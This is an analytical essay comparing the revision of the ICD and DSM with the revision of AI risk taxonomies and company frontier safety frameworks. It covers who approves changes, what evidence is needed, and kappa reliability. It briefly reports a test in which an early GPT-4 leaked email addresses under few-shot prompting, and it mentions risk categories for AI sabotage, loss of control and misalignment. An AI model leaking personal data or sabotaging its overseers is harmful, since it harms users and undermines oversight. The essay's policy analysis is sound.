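# Revising AI risk categories: lessons from the ICD and the DSM

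## What disease classifications and AI risk categories are for

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's (WHO) standard list for recording causes of death and illness. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, lists mental disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. Both have been revised many times, and each time the editors have had to incorporate new medical knowledge while keeping the statistics gathered under the old edition usable. They have not always succeeded. People who write lists of AI risks now face the same task. AI companies, legislators, test designers and keepers of incident records all sort AI harms or dangerous capabilities into named categories. They sometimes change those categories within a year or two, while WHO has usually taken ten years or more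 to produce a new edition.

### The ICD and the DSM

One use of the ICD is to turn death certificates into statistics. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how this works in the United States. A doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on the top line of the certificate, then works back, line by line, to the condition that started the sequence. A coder normally takes the condition on the lowest line used as the underlying cause and assigns it one ICD code. If the doctor has filled in the form wrongly, for example by listing the conditions in reverse order, the coder uses WHO's selection rules to choose the underlying cause. National figures for deaths from pneumonia or stomach cancer are counts of these codes. They therefore depend on the selection rules as well as the list of categories, and a revision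 can change either.

According to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), the ICD exists so that people can record and compare data on death and illness from different countries and times. Hospitals also use it to code patients' conditions, and Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *ICD-11*, list payment, service planning, safety monitoring and research among the uses of those records. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 132 countries are at some stage of implementing ICD-11, the current edition, which has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories.

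*Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (Rix, 2026) describes the DSM as a manual for one profession, or perhaps two, in a single country, whereas the ICD has to suit many kinds of health worker in countries with very different resources. Psychiatrists have few objective tests like those that identify a bacterium in blood. Instead, the DSM gives them rules for counting symptoms, such as requiring five or more from a list within the same two weeks.

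Besides guiding treatment, the resulting diagnoses are used in billing, insurance, research and legal work, according to Christensen in *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'*. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, requires an American adaptation of ICD codes, so the ICD and the DSM are used side by side. In Scotland, people who sue over psychiatric injury commonly state that they have a condition recognised in the ICD or the DSM. Judges there find this helpful but do not treat it as conclusive. In a 2022 case that Rix recounts, the court found a psychiatric injury that fell outside DSM-5.

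The ICD started as a list of causes of death. The International Statistical Institute adopted the first version, by the Paris statistician Jacques Bertillon, in 1893. Delegates from 26 countries met in Paris in 1900 to revise it and wanted a new revision every ten years. WHO took charge in 1948 with the sixth revision, which extended the list to illness and injury.

The DSM followed in 1952, and its origin is somewhat relevant to AI. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, American institutions were using five "official" systems by the 1950s, one each for the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the veterans' service and the prison association. The American Psychiatric Association set out to replace them with a single system.

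The table lists the main editions. From 1948 onward, the ICD dates are when WHO's editions came into effect. The numbers of disorders come from *The DSM*, a critical review of the manual.

| Year | ICD | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | First international revision of the list of causes of death (179 groups) | |
| 1909–1938 | Second to fifth revisions | |
| 1948 | ICD-6, the first under WHO | |
| 1952 | | DSM-I (108 disorders) |
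| 1958 | ICD-7 | |
| 1968 | ICD-8 | DSM-II (182) |
| 1979–1980 | ICD-9 (1979) | DSM-III (1980; 265) |
| 1987 | | DSM-III-R (292) |
| 1993–1994 | ICD-10 (1993) | DSM-IV (1994; 354) |
| 2000 | | DSM-IV-TR |
| 2013 | | DSM-5 |
| 2022 | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |

Countries often switch to a new edition later than WHO does. The United States coded deaths by ICD-9 from 1979 and moved to ICD-10 only in 1999. A revision replaces the whole edition, while an update changes parts of the current one. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), which came out in February, is an update.

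The next DSM may make that distinction less clear. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a committee's proposal to rename the book the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. The public radio station WBHM (2026) reports that the association plans an online "living document" and has set no strict timeline.

### What makes a list a classification

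WHO, following an international standard, defines a classification as a set of exhaustive and mutually exclusive categories, drawn up at one level of detail and for a particular purpose. Every case therefore belongs to exactly one category, so a statistician can add up the deaths in each category to get the total, with none missing or counted twice.

The editors of a statistical list have to impose both properties. Stroke involves the circulatory system and damages the brain, so it could reasonably be classified as either a circulatory or a neurological disease, and the editors have to choose one. To cover every case, they add residual categories such as "other specified" and "unspecified" for cases that fit no specific category.

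A terminology, meaning a list of defined terms, has no such place. As WHO points out, its users can report only what someone has already put into it. A new disease stays invisible until an editor adds its name, whereas a coder with a classification can at least file the first cases under "other". (ICD-11 has both parts, since WHO derives the statistical list from a much larger database of terms.)

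Rix doubts that mental disorders can meet this standard. Two kinds of anaemia can be clearly separate, with few patients in between, but major depression and generalised anxiety have no clear boundary. He would rather call both books nomenclatures, or agreed sets of names.

He is probably right about the disorders, but the objection weakens the statistics less than one might expect. Counting requires people to draw the line in the same place, even if that place is arbitrary. WHO's history of the ICD includes an early example. In 1662 John Graunt used London death records with headings such as "teeth and worms" and "livergrown" to estimate that 36% of children died before the age of six. Later evidence suggests that he was about right.

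A drawback of an arbitrary line is that the next committee can easily move it. The editors of DSM-5 kept roughly the same number of disorders but changed the thresholds for diagnosing some of them. *The DSM* estimates that this could raise the numbers for some diagnoses by as much as 28%. A reader who compared only the names of the disorders in the two editions would miss the new thresholds.

### Four kinds of AI risk classification

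An AI risk classification is any published scheme that sorts AI harms, dangerous capabilities or uses into named categories or levels. The definition is deliberately loose because the schemes in use serve quite different purposes.

AI companies write frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps when a model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and a model that reaches either one needs extra safeguards. A category in such a framework works rather like a diagnosis that commits the doctor to a treatment.

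The European Union's AI Act also uses lists. It bans the practices in Article 5 and places heavy duties on the "high-risk" uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, note that the high-risk list can be amended without passing a new law. But the Act has no proper residual category like "other specified", under which a novel disease would still be counted in the statistics. A use that appears neither in Annex III nor under the product-safety laws the Act refers to is therefore not subject to the high-risk duties.

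Safety benchmarks use hazard categories to organise test questions. The first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, came out in December 2024 with twelve categories, including violent crimes, hate and privacy. Testers send prompts from every category to a system and count the unsafe answers. In practice, a category's prompts and grading rules determine what it means.

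Risk and incident databases come closest to what the ICD does. The AIAAIC repository, an open collection, holds more than 2,200 AI incidents, which its editors label by sector, technology, purpose and impact. One extension of its scheme divides harms into 9 broad categories and 69 narrower ones. The resemblance to death statistics goes only so far, though. Rich countries certify nearly every death, while AIAAIC collects incidents that the media have covered, so a rise in one category may reflect a change in what journalists find interesting. (Other databases collect possible risks rather than events, the MIT AI Risk Repository being the best known.)

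*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and argues that, because there are so many, regulators cannot easily compare one auditor's results with another's. The taxonomies differ in how finely they sort risks and in what they sort them by. IBM's risk atlas sorts risks by where they originate (training data, inference, output and so on), while one of the two taxonomies in the MIT repository sorts them by their consequences.

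In 1853 an international congress in Brussels asked two statisticians, William Farr of England and Marc d'Espine of Geneva, for a single list of causes of death. They brought separate lists to the next congress, in Paris in 1855. Farr had arranged his largely by kind of disease and part of the body, and d'Espine had sorted his by the nature of the disease, such as gouty or herpetic. The Paris congress adopted a compromise list of 139 headings, which never won universal acceptance.

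The figure of 74 somewhat overstates the practical problem. Golpayegani and colleagues observe that most AI risk taxonomies have appeared only in research papers, and nobody is required to follow those. But the schemes that people do use also differ. The auditing firm Eticas, whose taxonomy Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe, compared its category for leaks of personal data with seven outside frameworks. The firm found an exact equivalent in four, a close one in two, and only a narrower provision, on attacks against confidentiality, in the EU AI Act. Anyone who pooled "privacy" findings across the seven would be combining somewhat different things. Farr made much the same complaint in 1839, when doctors had three or four names for each disease and used each name for three or four diseases.

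### Current or comparable

Even if everybody agreed on one list, they would still have to decide when to change it. A category that never changes gradually stops describing the world, but changing it breaks the series of figures collected under it.

ICD-9 illustrates the first danger. It came into effect in 1979, two years before doctors first described AIDS, and had no category for the disease. The delegates who met in 1989 to prepare ICD-10 discussed the difficulties that arose because new diseases had appeared during the many years ICD-9 was in use and WHO had no mechanism for adding them.

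The change to ICD-10 illustrates the second. Its editors moved transient ischaemic attacks, which are brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain, from diseases of the circulatory system to diseases of the nervous system. When the United States adopted ICD-10 in 1999, the few deaths that coders attributed to these attacks were counted in the nervous system total instead of the circulatory total. A graph would show the circulatory total dipping and the nervous system total rising, even though patients were dying of the same things as before.

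The numbers are small in that case. They will be larger with ICD-11, because WHO has moved stroke itself to the neurology chapter. Researchers can still trace stroke across the move if they follow it as its own category, and Harrison and colleagues stress that WHO designed ICD-11 to preserve continuity for major causes. But the chapter totals will show a break in each country when it switches. Anderson and colleagues accept such breaks because, although revisions are costly and often disrupt the time series badly, the statistics would fall behind medicine without them.

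AI auditors have already faced the same conflict. Version 2.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy had a category for leaks of personally identifiable information, called "PII leakage". To show how an audit works, Galdon Clavell and colleagues took published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The model leaked email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% when it contained one and 84% when it contained three. In version 3.0.0, Eticas broadened the category and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The new category presumably covers more of what worries a company that uses AI. But a model tested against it might look worse than the early GPT-4 just because more things now count as a leak. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore record the GPT-4 result as belonging to version 2.0.0.

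Leaving the category alone would also have caused problems, and in AI such problems develop quickly. The Eticas taxonomy now has a top-level category for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major regulations predate the use of such systems. The legal texts also keep changing. Golpayegani and colleagues examined seven successive versions of the EU AI Act dating from April 2021 to July 2024, and a set of amendments came into force in July 2026. The DSM's definition of "mental disorder" has changed more slowly. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares six versions from about forty years, 1980 to 2022, and several of them differ by only a few words.

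Medicine's experience is evidence about AI only by analogy. Unlike diseases, AI systems are products that their makers keep altering, and a practice that works for death certificates may fail for model evaluations. The analogy could also hold for only some parts of a revision system. WHO's way of labelling concepts might carry over well even if its timetable would not. The comparison therefore has to consider each part separately: who decides on a change, what evidence they ask for, whose interests are at stake, how often they revise, how they keep a category's meaning fixed, and how they measure the discontinuity when that meaning changes.

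## Who has the authority to change the categories

WHO owns the ICD and makes the final decision on every change, after several committees with different roles have given their views. A specialist who discovers a disease cannot add it to the classification, and neither can a committee of specialists in that disease. The American Psychiatric Association alone makes the final decision about the DSM, though it now accepts suggestions from anyone. At AI companies, people inside the firm usually both propose changes and decide on them.

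### How a proposal becomes an ICD-11 category

A neurologist who wants ICD-11 to have a separate category for a newly described form of encephalitis can propose it without an official position or her government's support. Under the maintenance rules in WHO's reference guide, she registers on an online platform with her full name and affiliation and declares any conflict of interest. She then writes about 500 words explaining the change, with a description of the disease and references to published work. Because she wants a new code, she should also say how coders would file these cases if WHO rejected the proposal. A new code affects the statistics, so she has to estimate the effect, for example how often coders would use it.

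The first check, which WHO calls triage, establishes whether the proposal is complete and who should look at it. Incomplete proposals go back to their authors. WHO's own team deals with spelling mistakes and synonyms, but a new disease goes to four groups:

- The Mortality Reference Group covers cause-of-death statistics.
- The Morbidity Reference Group covers records of illness.
- The Medical and Scientific Advisory Committee (MSAC) covers the medicine.
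- The Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee (CSAC) oversees the whole process.

The groups work in parallel on the proposals that WHO collects at the end of each February. They comment in two rounds, the first lasting two months and the second one month, with time for edits in between. A smaller group of CSAC's co-chairs and secretariat, WHO staff and WHO-selected experts then decides whether each proposal is ready for the full CSAC. This group recommends accepting or rejecting the proposal, sometimes in a modified version, and the secretariat posts the recommendation and any modifications in the proposal's public comments. CSAC decides at a meeting in October.

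Even if CSAC accepts the new encephalitis, the disease may not get its own code. WHO describes its database as having a shoreline. Entities above the shoreline become categories that are counted separately in the statistics, while those below it become index terms that point coders to an existing category. The neurologist may not know the difference when she writes her proposal, so CSAC has to decide which side of the shoreline the disease belongs on.

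CSAC's voting members either come from WHO's collaborating centres, which are institutions that work on the classifications, or are technical representatives nominated by governments. The co-chairs of the medical committee and the reference groups also sit on CSAC, but they may only comment. The doctors who know most about encephalitis can therefore explain why it deserves a category, but the voting members must agree before it gets one.

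CSAC's members must agree by consensus, even though the platform labels the final stage "voting". If they agree, CSAC sends WHO a recommendation and WHO decides. If they cannot, they may defer the proposal to a later cycle while WHO arbitrates, or settle it in a face-to-face meeting. A consensus rule probably favours the existing list, since a few objectors can hold up a new category, while existing categories stay without needing a new consensus.

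In its May 2026 fact sheet, WHO reports that it has processed more than 18,000 proposals from contributors in 99 countries. That total presumably includes rejected proposals and many small corrections, so it is better evidence that people use the platform than that they have much influence over the classification.

The WHO Constitution gives the World Health Assembly, where all of WHO's member states are represented, the authority to adopt regulations on the naming of diseases and causes of death. The Assembly adopts each new revision of the ICD as a whole, as it did with ICD-11 in 2019, rather than considering proposals one by one. Governments therefore accept the list once and leave its upkeep to the committees. However, some structural changes, such as giving an existing category a different code, have to wait for the next revision, which the Assembly must adopt.

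WHO protects this authority with copyright. Anyone may use ICD-11 free of charge, but the licence forbids publishing an altered version or using the material to develop a different standard. A country that dislikes a category can argue against it on the platform, but it cannot publish its own version of ICD-11 without WHO's agreement.

### The DSM has one owner

The American Psychiatric Association owns and sells the DSM. For DSM-5, it appointed a task force to oversee the edition and work groups of specialists to draft the criteria for each family of disorders. The association's Board of Trustees approved the result in December 2012. No government voted on it, although insurers and courts outside the association rely on the diagnoses.

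After DSM-5, the association opened a permanent online portal where anyone can propose adding a disorder, deleting one or changing its criteria. A steering committee screens the submissions and sends the promising ones to a review committee for the relevant field. The association invites public comment on the changes it is considering. Its Assembly, which represents the members, and its Board of Trustees then vote. Prolonged grief disorder entered the 2022 text revision through this process.

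The portal has made proposing a change to the DSM much more like proposing one to the ICD, but it has done less to change who decides. A psychologist or a patient can now propose a change, but psychiatrists still make the final decision, through an association that earns money from the manual and represents a profession with a stake in what counts as a disorder. Those interests would exist even if no member of a DSM panel had ever taken a payment from a drug company. An advantage of the arrangement is that one body is clearly responsible for the manual and can change it without first getting dozens of countries to agree.

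### Who approves a change at an AI company

AI companies' frontier safety frameworks resemble the DSM in having a single owner, but the companies have no equivalent of the portal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to change the categories. An internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group first reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The Board of Directors can reverse a decision, and one of its committees monitors the process.

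OpenAI promises little about consultation. It says it takes account of feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". It explained the changes themselves more fully, publishing the April 2025 version with a twelve-item change log and about a page of reasons for the new categories. OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts and now formally tracks only one of them, self-improvement. It moved the other two, along with nuclear and radiological capabilities, to a new list of research topics. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether and gave a reason that others can dispute. It said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

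Anthropic places the decision one level higher, with its Board. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. In April 2026 the trust gained the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still does not need its consent to change the categories.

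Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and logs the changes. There have been nine versions since September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as current on December 2. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the policy, including two revised thresholds.

A record of changes may omit the reasons for them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund examined the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had added a category for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems and divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It had also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why in the new policy. Williams and Freund could only suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. By contrast, WHO requires anyone who proposes deleting a category to supply a written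 rationale with citations.

Outsiders have some informal influence. Version 3.0 contained a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and readers noticed that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress in capabilities. Anthropic responded within six weeks by specifying that it meant capabilities, according to its online update notes (Anthropic, 2026). That is quicker than anything in WHO's procedure for new categories. But the readers had no right to an answer, and the company could have ignored a less welcome suggestion without leaving any public record of it.

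Google DeepMind has also announced its changes publicly. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) appended a note to the same announcement, introducing "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. Its announcements give more information about the new levels than about who approves them. Under the framework's February 2025 version, internal councils approve the company's response when a model nears a threshold, which is a different power from changing the threshold.

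AI companies are often vague about who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance, and the highest overall score was Anthropic's, at 34%. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto on major steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. They also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

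Those scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm with careful but unwritten procedures would score badly. That seems fair here, because an unwritten procedure is of little use to an outsider who wants to know why a category has disappeared.

### What the European Commission can change

Public bodies in the European Union also write AI risk categories, and the power to change them varies by list. The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a legal instrument that amends details of a law using powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council of member states.

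| Change | Who can make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a high-risk use in Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | The use falls within one of the annex's eight existing areas, and its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed |
| Remove a high-risk use | Commission, by delegated act | The use no longer poses a significant risk, and removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection |
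| Add a ninth area to Annex III | Parliament and Council | They have to amend the Act itself |
| Move the 10^25 compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient |
| Change the systemic risks named in the Code of Practice | No single body; the Commission's AI Office can organise a review | The Act has no fixed procedure for amending the list |

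The condition about existing areas limits what the Commission can add. Employment is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could add another workplace use alongside hiring if the risk was high enough. But it would struggle to add companion chatbots for lonely people, however much harm they did, because they do not obviously belong to any of the eight.

The Commission also has to consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. At WHO, member states approve the whole classification first and then let committees maintain it, whereas the EU's legislators keep the right to block each amendment.

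The compute threshold for general-purpose models is 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer that trains a model with more than this has to notify the Commission, and the law treats the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the Commission decides when that is.

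The Code of Practice came about differently. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the AI Office organised and in which companies, academics and civil society groups took part. Developers may sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
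- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review of such codes, but the article does not give it the power to rewrite them. Adding a fifth named risk would probably require another round of drafting, and a company that objected could decline to sign and show compliance another way.

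This authority is weak, but it has already had an effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. It covers all four of the Code's risks. One of these is harmful manipulation, which partly overlaps with persuasion, a category OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. OpenAI's chief executive can revise the categories in the Preparedness Framework, but those in the new framework follow categories set outside the company.

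California relies more on disclosure. Its law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them define their own capability thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes it harder to delete a category without explanation, but a company can still delete one if it gives a reason.

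### Developers as judges of their own categories

One objection to companies revising their own risk categories is that they are also deciding how much their safety policies will burden them. A company that lowers a threshold may have to delay a product, and one that deletes a category has fewer tests to run.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Williams and Freund report that the company argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would lead to costly safeguards or even a pause. Events in February 2026 show why outsiders worry. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Reaching the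 threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, and the obligation disappeared.

A self-interested company might well behave like this, and so might an honest one that had found a threshold impossible to measure. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one, which is consistent with good faith. But outsiders have no good way to tell a justified change from a convenient one, and this is a drawback of letting a company revise its own categories even when it is acting in good faith.

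But companies do sometimes rule against themselves. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the day after reaching that conclusion. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued with the rest under tighter controls.

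Anthropic made a similar admission in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company states that it has met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. It based the determination on what it expects from future models. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus omits, so securities law may partly explain this frankness. Both companies were also applying thresholds they had already published. Their admissions suggest that they apply existing categories honestly, but are weaker evidence of how they would rewrite them.

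Defenders of self-revision reply that only developers know enough to do it. For some categories this is largely true. Anthropic's research threshold depends on how fast its models are improving compared with earlier years, and on how much of that improvement comes from AI doing the research. Outsiders cannot easily see either. Developers will also probably be the first to notice a capability that nobody has named.

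The reply fails for other categories, by the companies' own account. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to its research list partly because the relevant expertise is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk on its own. The government has that knowledge. The same may be largely true of biological weapons, where the hard part is often judging what a real attacker could do with a model's help.

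Specialists should be heard because they know the most about a category, but it doesn't follow that they should have the deciding vote. WHO's medical committee knows more about encephalitis than most of CSAC's voting members do. The specialists still influence the result, because they can write proposals and comment on them, and the voting members have to consider what they write.

A defender could rightly answer that medical evidence is mostly published while a company's evidence is mostly secret, but Anthropic's policy already contains a partial solution. For certain risk reports, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete text and ask them to publish their assessment. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have neither a financial interest in the company nor close personal ties to anyone there. The review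 is now compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for a review. Extending it to changes in the categories would not require a new kind of institution.

It would require more reviewers, though. Anthropic points out that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create some by committing to work with them, and that until it does, it will be "grading its own homework". They also think companies should keep revising their frameworks and the industry should not settle on one approach too early. An outside body with a consensus rule like CSAC's might well have left Anthropic's unmeasurable threshold in place for another year.

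A company's conflict of interest arises mostly when it loosens its rules, so it could need a disinterested body's agreement only to remove a category or raise a threshold. It could still add a category or lower a threshold on its own authority, which would keep the first response to a new danger quick. This check would not catch every abuse, since a large company might add a category in the hope that regulators would impose it on smaller rivals. But it would cover the changes that outsiders have most reason to distrust, including the removal of nuclear risks and the February change to the research threshold. Anthropic goes further in principle, writing in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer, including Anthropic.

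## What evidence is needed to add or remove a category

A body with the authority to change a classification also needs a standard for judging proposals. If the standard is too low, the list fills up with categories that people apply inconsistently, and if it is too high, new diseases or dangers stay under "other" for years. WHO and the American Psychiatric Association have both set standards between these extremes, but they rely on rather different kinds of evidence.

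### Five tests for an ICD-11 category

WHO lists five considerations for deciding whether a disease should have a category of its own:

- Epidemiological evidence: how often the condition appears in coded records of death and illness.
- Clinical evidence: what the medical specialties can show about the disease.
- Granularity: the minimum detail that countries report and find useful in mortality statistics or primary care.
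- Continuity: preserving the level of detail that the ICD already has.
- Parsimony: limiting the number of categories that countries have to report internationally.

A committee can judge the clinical evidence by looking for the features WHO usually uses to define a disease. These include a known pattern of symptoms, an underlying cause, a typical course, a known response to treatment, and links to genes or the environment. A newly described encephalitis might have strong clinical evidence but still be too rare for its own category, because most countries would record only a handful of cases a year.

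The considerations often conflict, and WHO does not say how to weigh them. Specialists tend to want finer categories, while statisticians worry about small numbers. William Farr saw in the 1830s that a very detailed list would leave too few deaths under each heading to draw any conclusion from. Continuity is a reason to keep existing categories. A rare disease that would not be given a category today may keep the one it has, since deleting it would lose detail.

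The frequency test requires counting cases of a disease that does not yet have its own code. WHO's database of terms makes this possible by giving every disease in it an identifier, even one that serves only as an index term for a broader category. A hospital can store that identifier with the patient's record while the national statistics count the case under "other specified". Years later, a researcher can count the stored identifiers and use the total to support a proposal. WHO requires little for a disease to enter the database and says that inclusion does not mean it endorses the condition. The method works only where hospitals keep the identifiers, because a register that stores only codes loses the information.

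Other proposals concern where a disease belongs. Oesophageal cancer, like stroke, fits two chapters. It could go under cancers or digestive diseases, and evidence cannot show that either is more correct. When in doubt, WHO's editors give priority to certain chapters, including those for infections and cancers, over the chapters for parts of the body. WHO says that such decisions depend on "international agreement and legacy", so a condition usually stays where it was in the previous edition. Stroke, however, moved to the neurology chapter because the agreement about where to count it changed, though doctors had long known that strokes damage the brain.

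WHO's platform does not accept a proposal that lacks a rationale, a description or a definition. Proposers must also say how coders would file the cases if WHO refused, which is perhaps more useful because it makes the committee compare the new category with an actual alternative. If the cases would be scattered over several unrelated categories, the statistics lose information about them. If they would all go to one suitable category, an index term may be enough. Sometimes a combination of existing codes will do. WHO's example is a country that wants a separate category for uncontrolled type 1 diabetes, which it may not need if coders can add that detail to the ordinary diabetes code.

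### Reliability, validity and kappa

Psychiatrists have few objective tests, so the DSM's editors pay more attention to whether doctors agree. A diagnosis is reliable if different doctors who examine the same patient reach the same conclusion. It is valid if it identifies a real disorder, for example one with a predictable course or a characteristic response to treatment.

A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and psychiatrists could presumably have agreed quite well about which patients were homosexual. An unreliable diagnosis is harder to validate, because if doctors cannot agree on who has a disorder, researchers testing a treatment for it will study a mixed group of patients and get a muddled result.

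In 1970 the American psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence for validity: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, boundaries with other disorders, follow-up of patients, and studies of their families. Most of these take years to collect. Reliability is much quicker to measure, which may be one reason it has been so prominent in debates about the DSM.

The simplest measure would be the percentage of patients on whom two doctors agree. But they would agree on some patients even if they were guessing. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the kappa statistic in 1960 to correct for this:

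κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of patients on whom the doctors agree, and p_e is the proportion on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each makes the diagnosis. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

Suppose that two doctors each see the same 100 patients and decide whether they have depression:

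| | Second doctor: depression | Second doctor: no depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: depression | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First doctor: no depression | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 15 + 55 = 70 patients, so p_o is 0.70. Each diagnoses depression in 30% of patients. By chance, both would do so in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and neither would in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Although the doctors agree on 70% of patients, the second confirms only half of the first's diagnoses of depression.

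The percentage of agreement overstates reliability even more when a condition is rare. If each doctor diagnoses five patients out of 100, and only two patients are diagnosed by both, the doctors agree on 94% of the patients, but kappa is just 0.37. The percentage would also be misleadingly high for two graders looking for rare dangerous answers from an AI model, since they would agree about nearly all the harmless ones.

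### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, seven treating adults and four treating children. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. The centres enrolled 2,246 patients, most of whom had two interviews with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither clinician knew what anyone else had diagnosed. They interviewed patients as usual, without a script, because the association wanted to know how the criteria would perform in ordinary practice.

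The trials used a version of kappa that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable. (For the example above it gives the same answer.) These are some of the results, combined across centres:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (including dementia) | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
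| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | 0.25 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 |

Regier and colleagues had enough patients to report on 23 diagnoses. They rated agreement as good or very good for 14 of them, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. For another eight diagnoses, no centre had enough patients for a precise estimate.

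Whether 0.28 is good enough depends partly on convention. Before the results appeared, Helena Kraemer, a statistician who helped design the trials, and several colleagues had argued that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, objected that its trials had required about 0.7 for good agreement.

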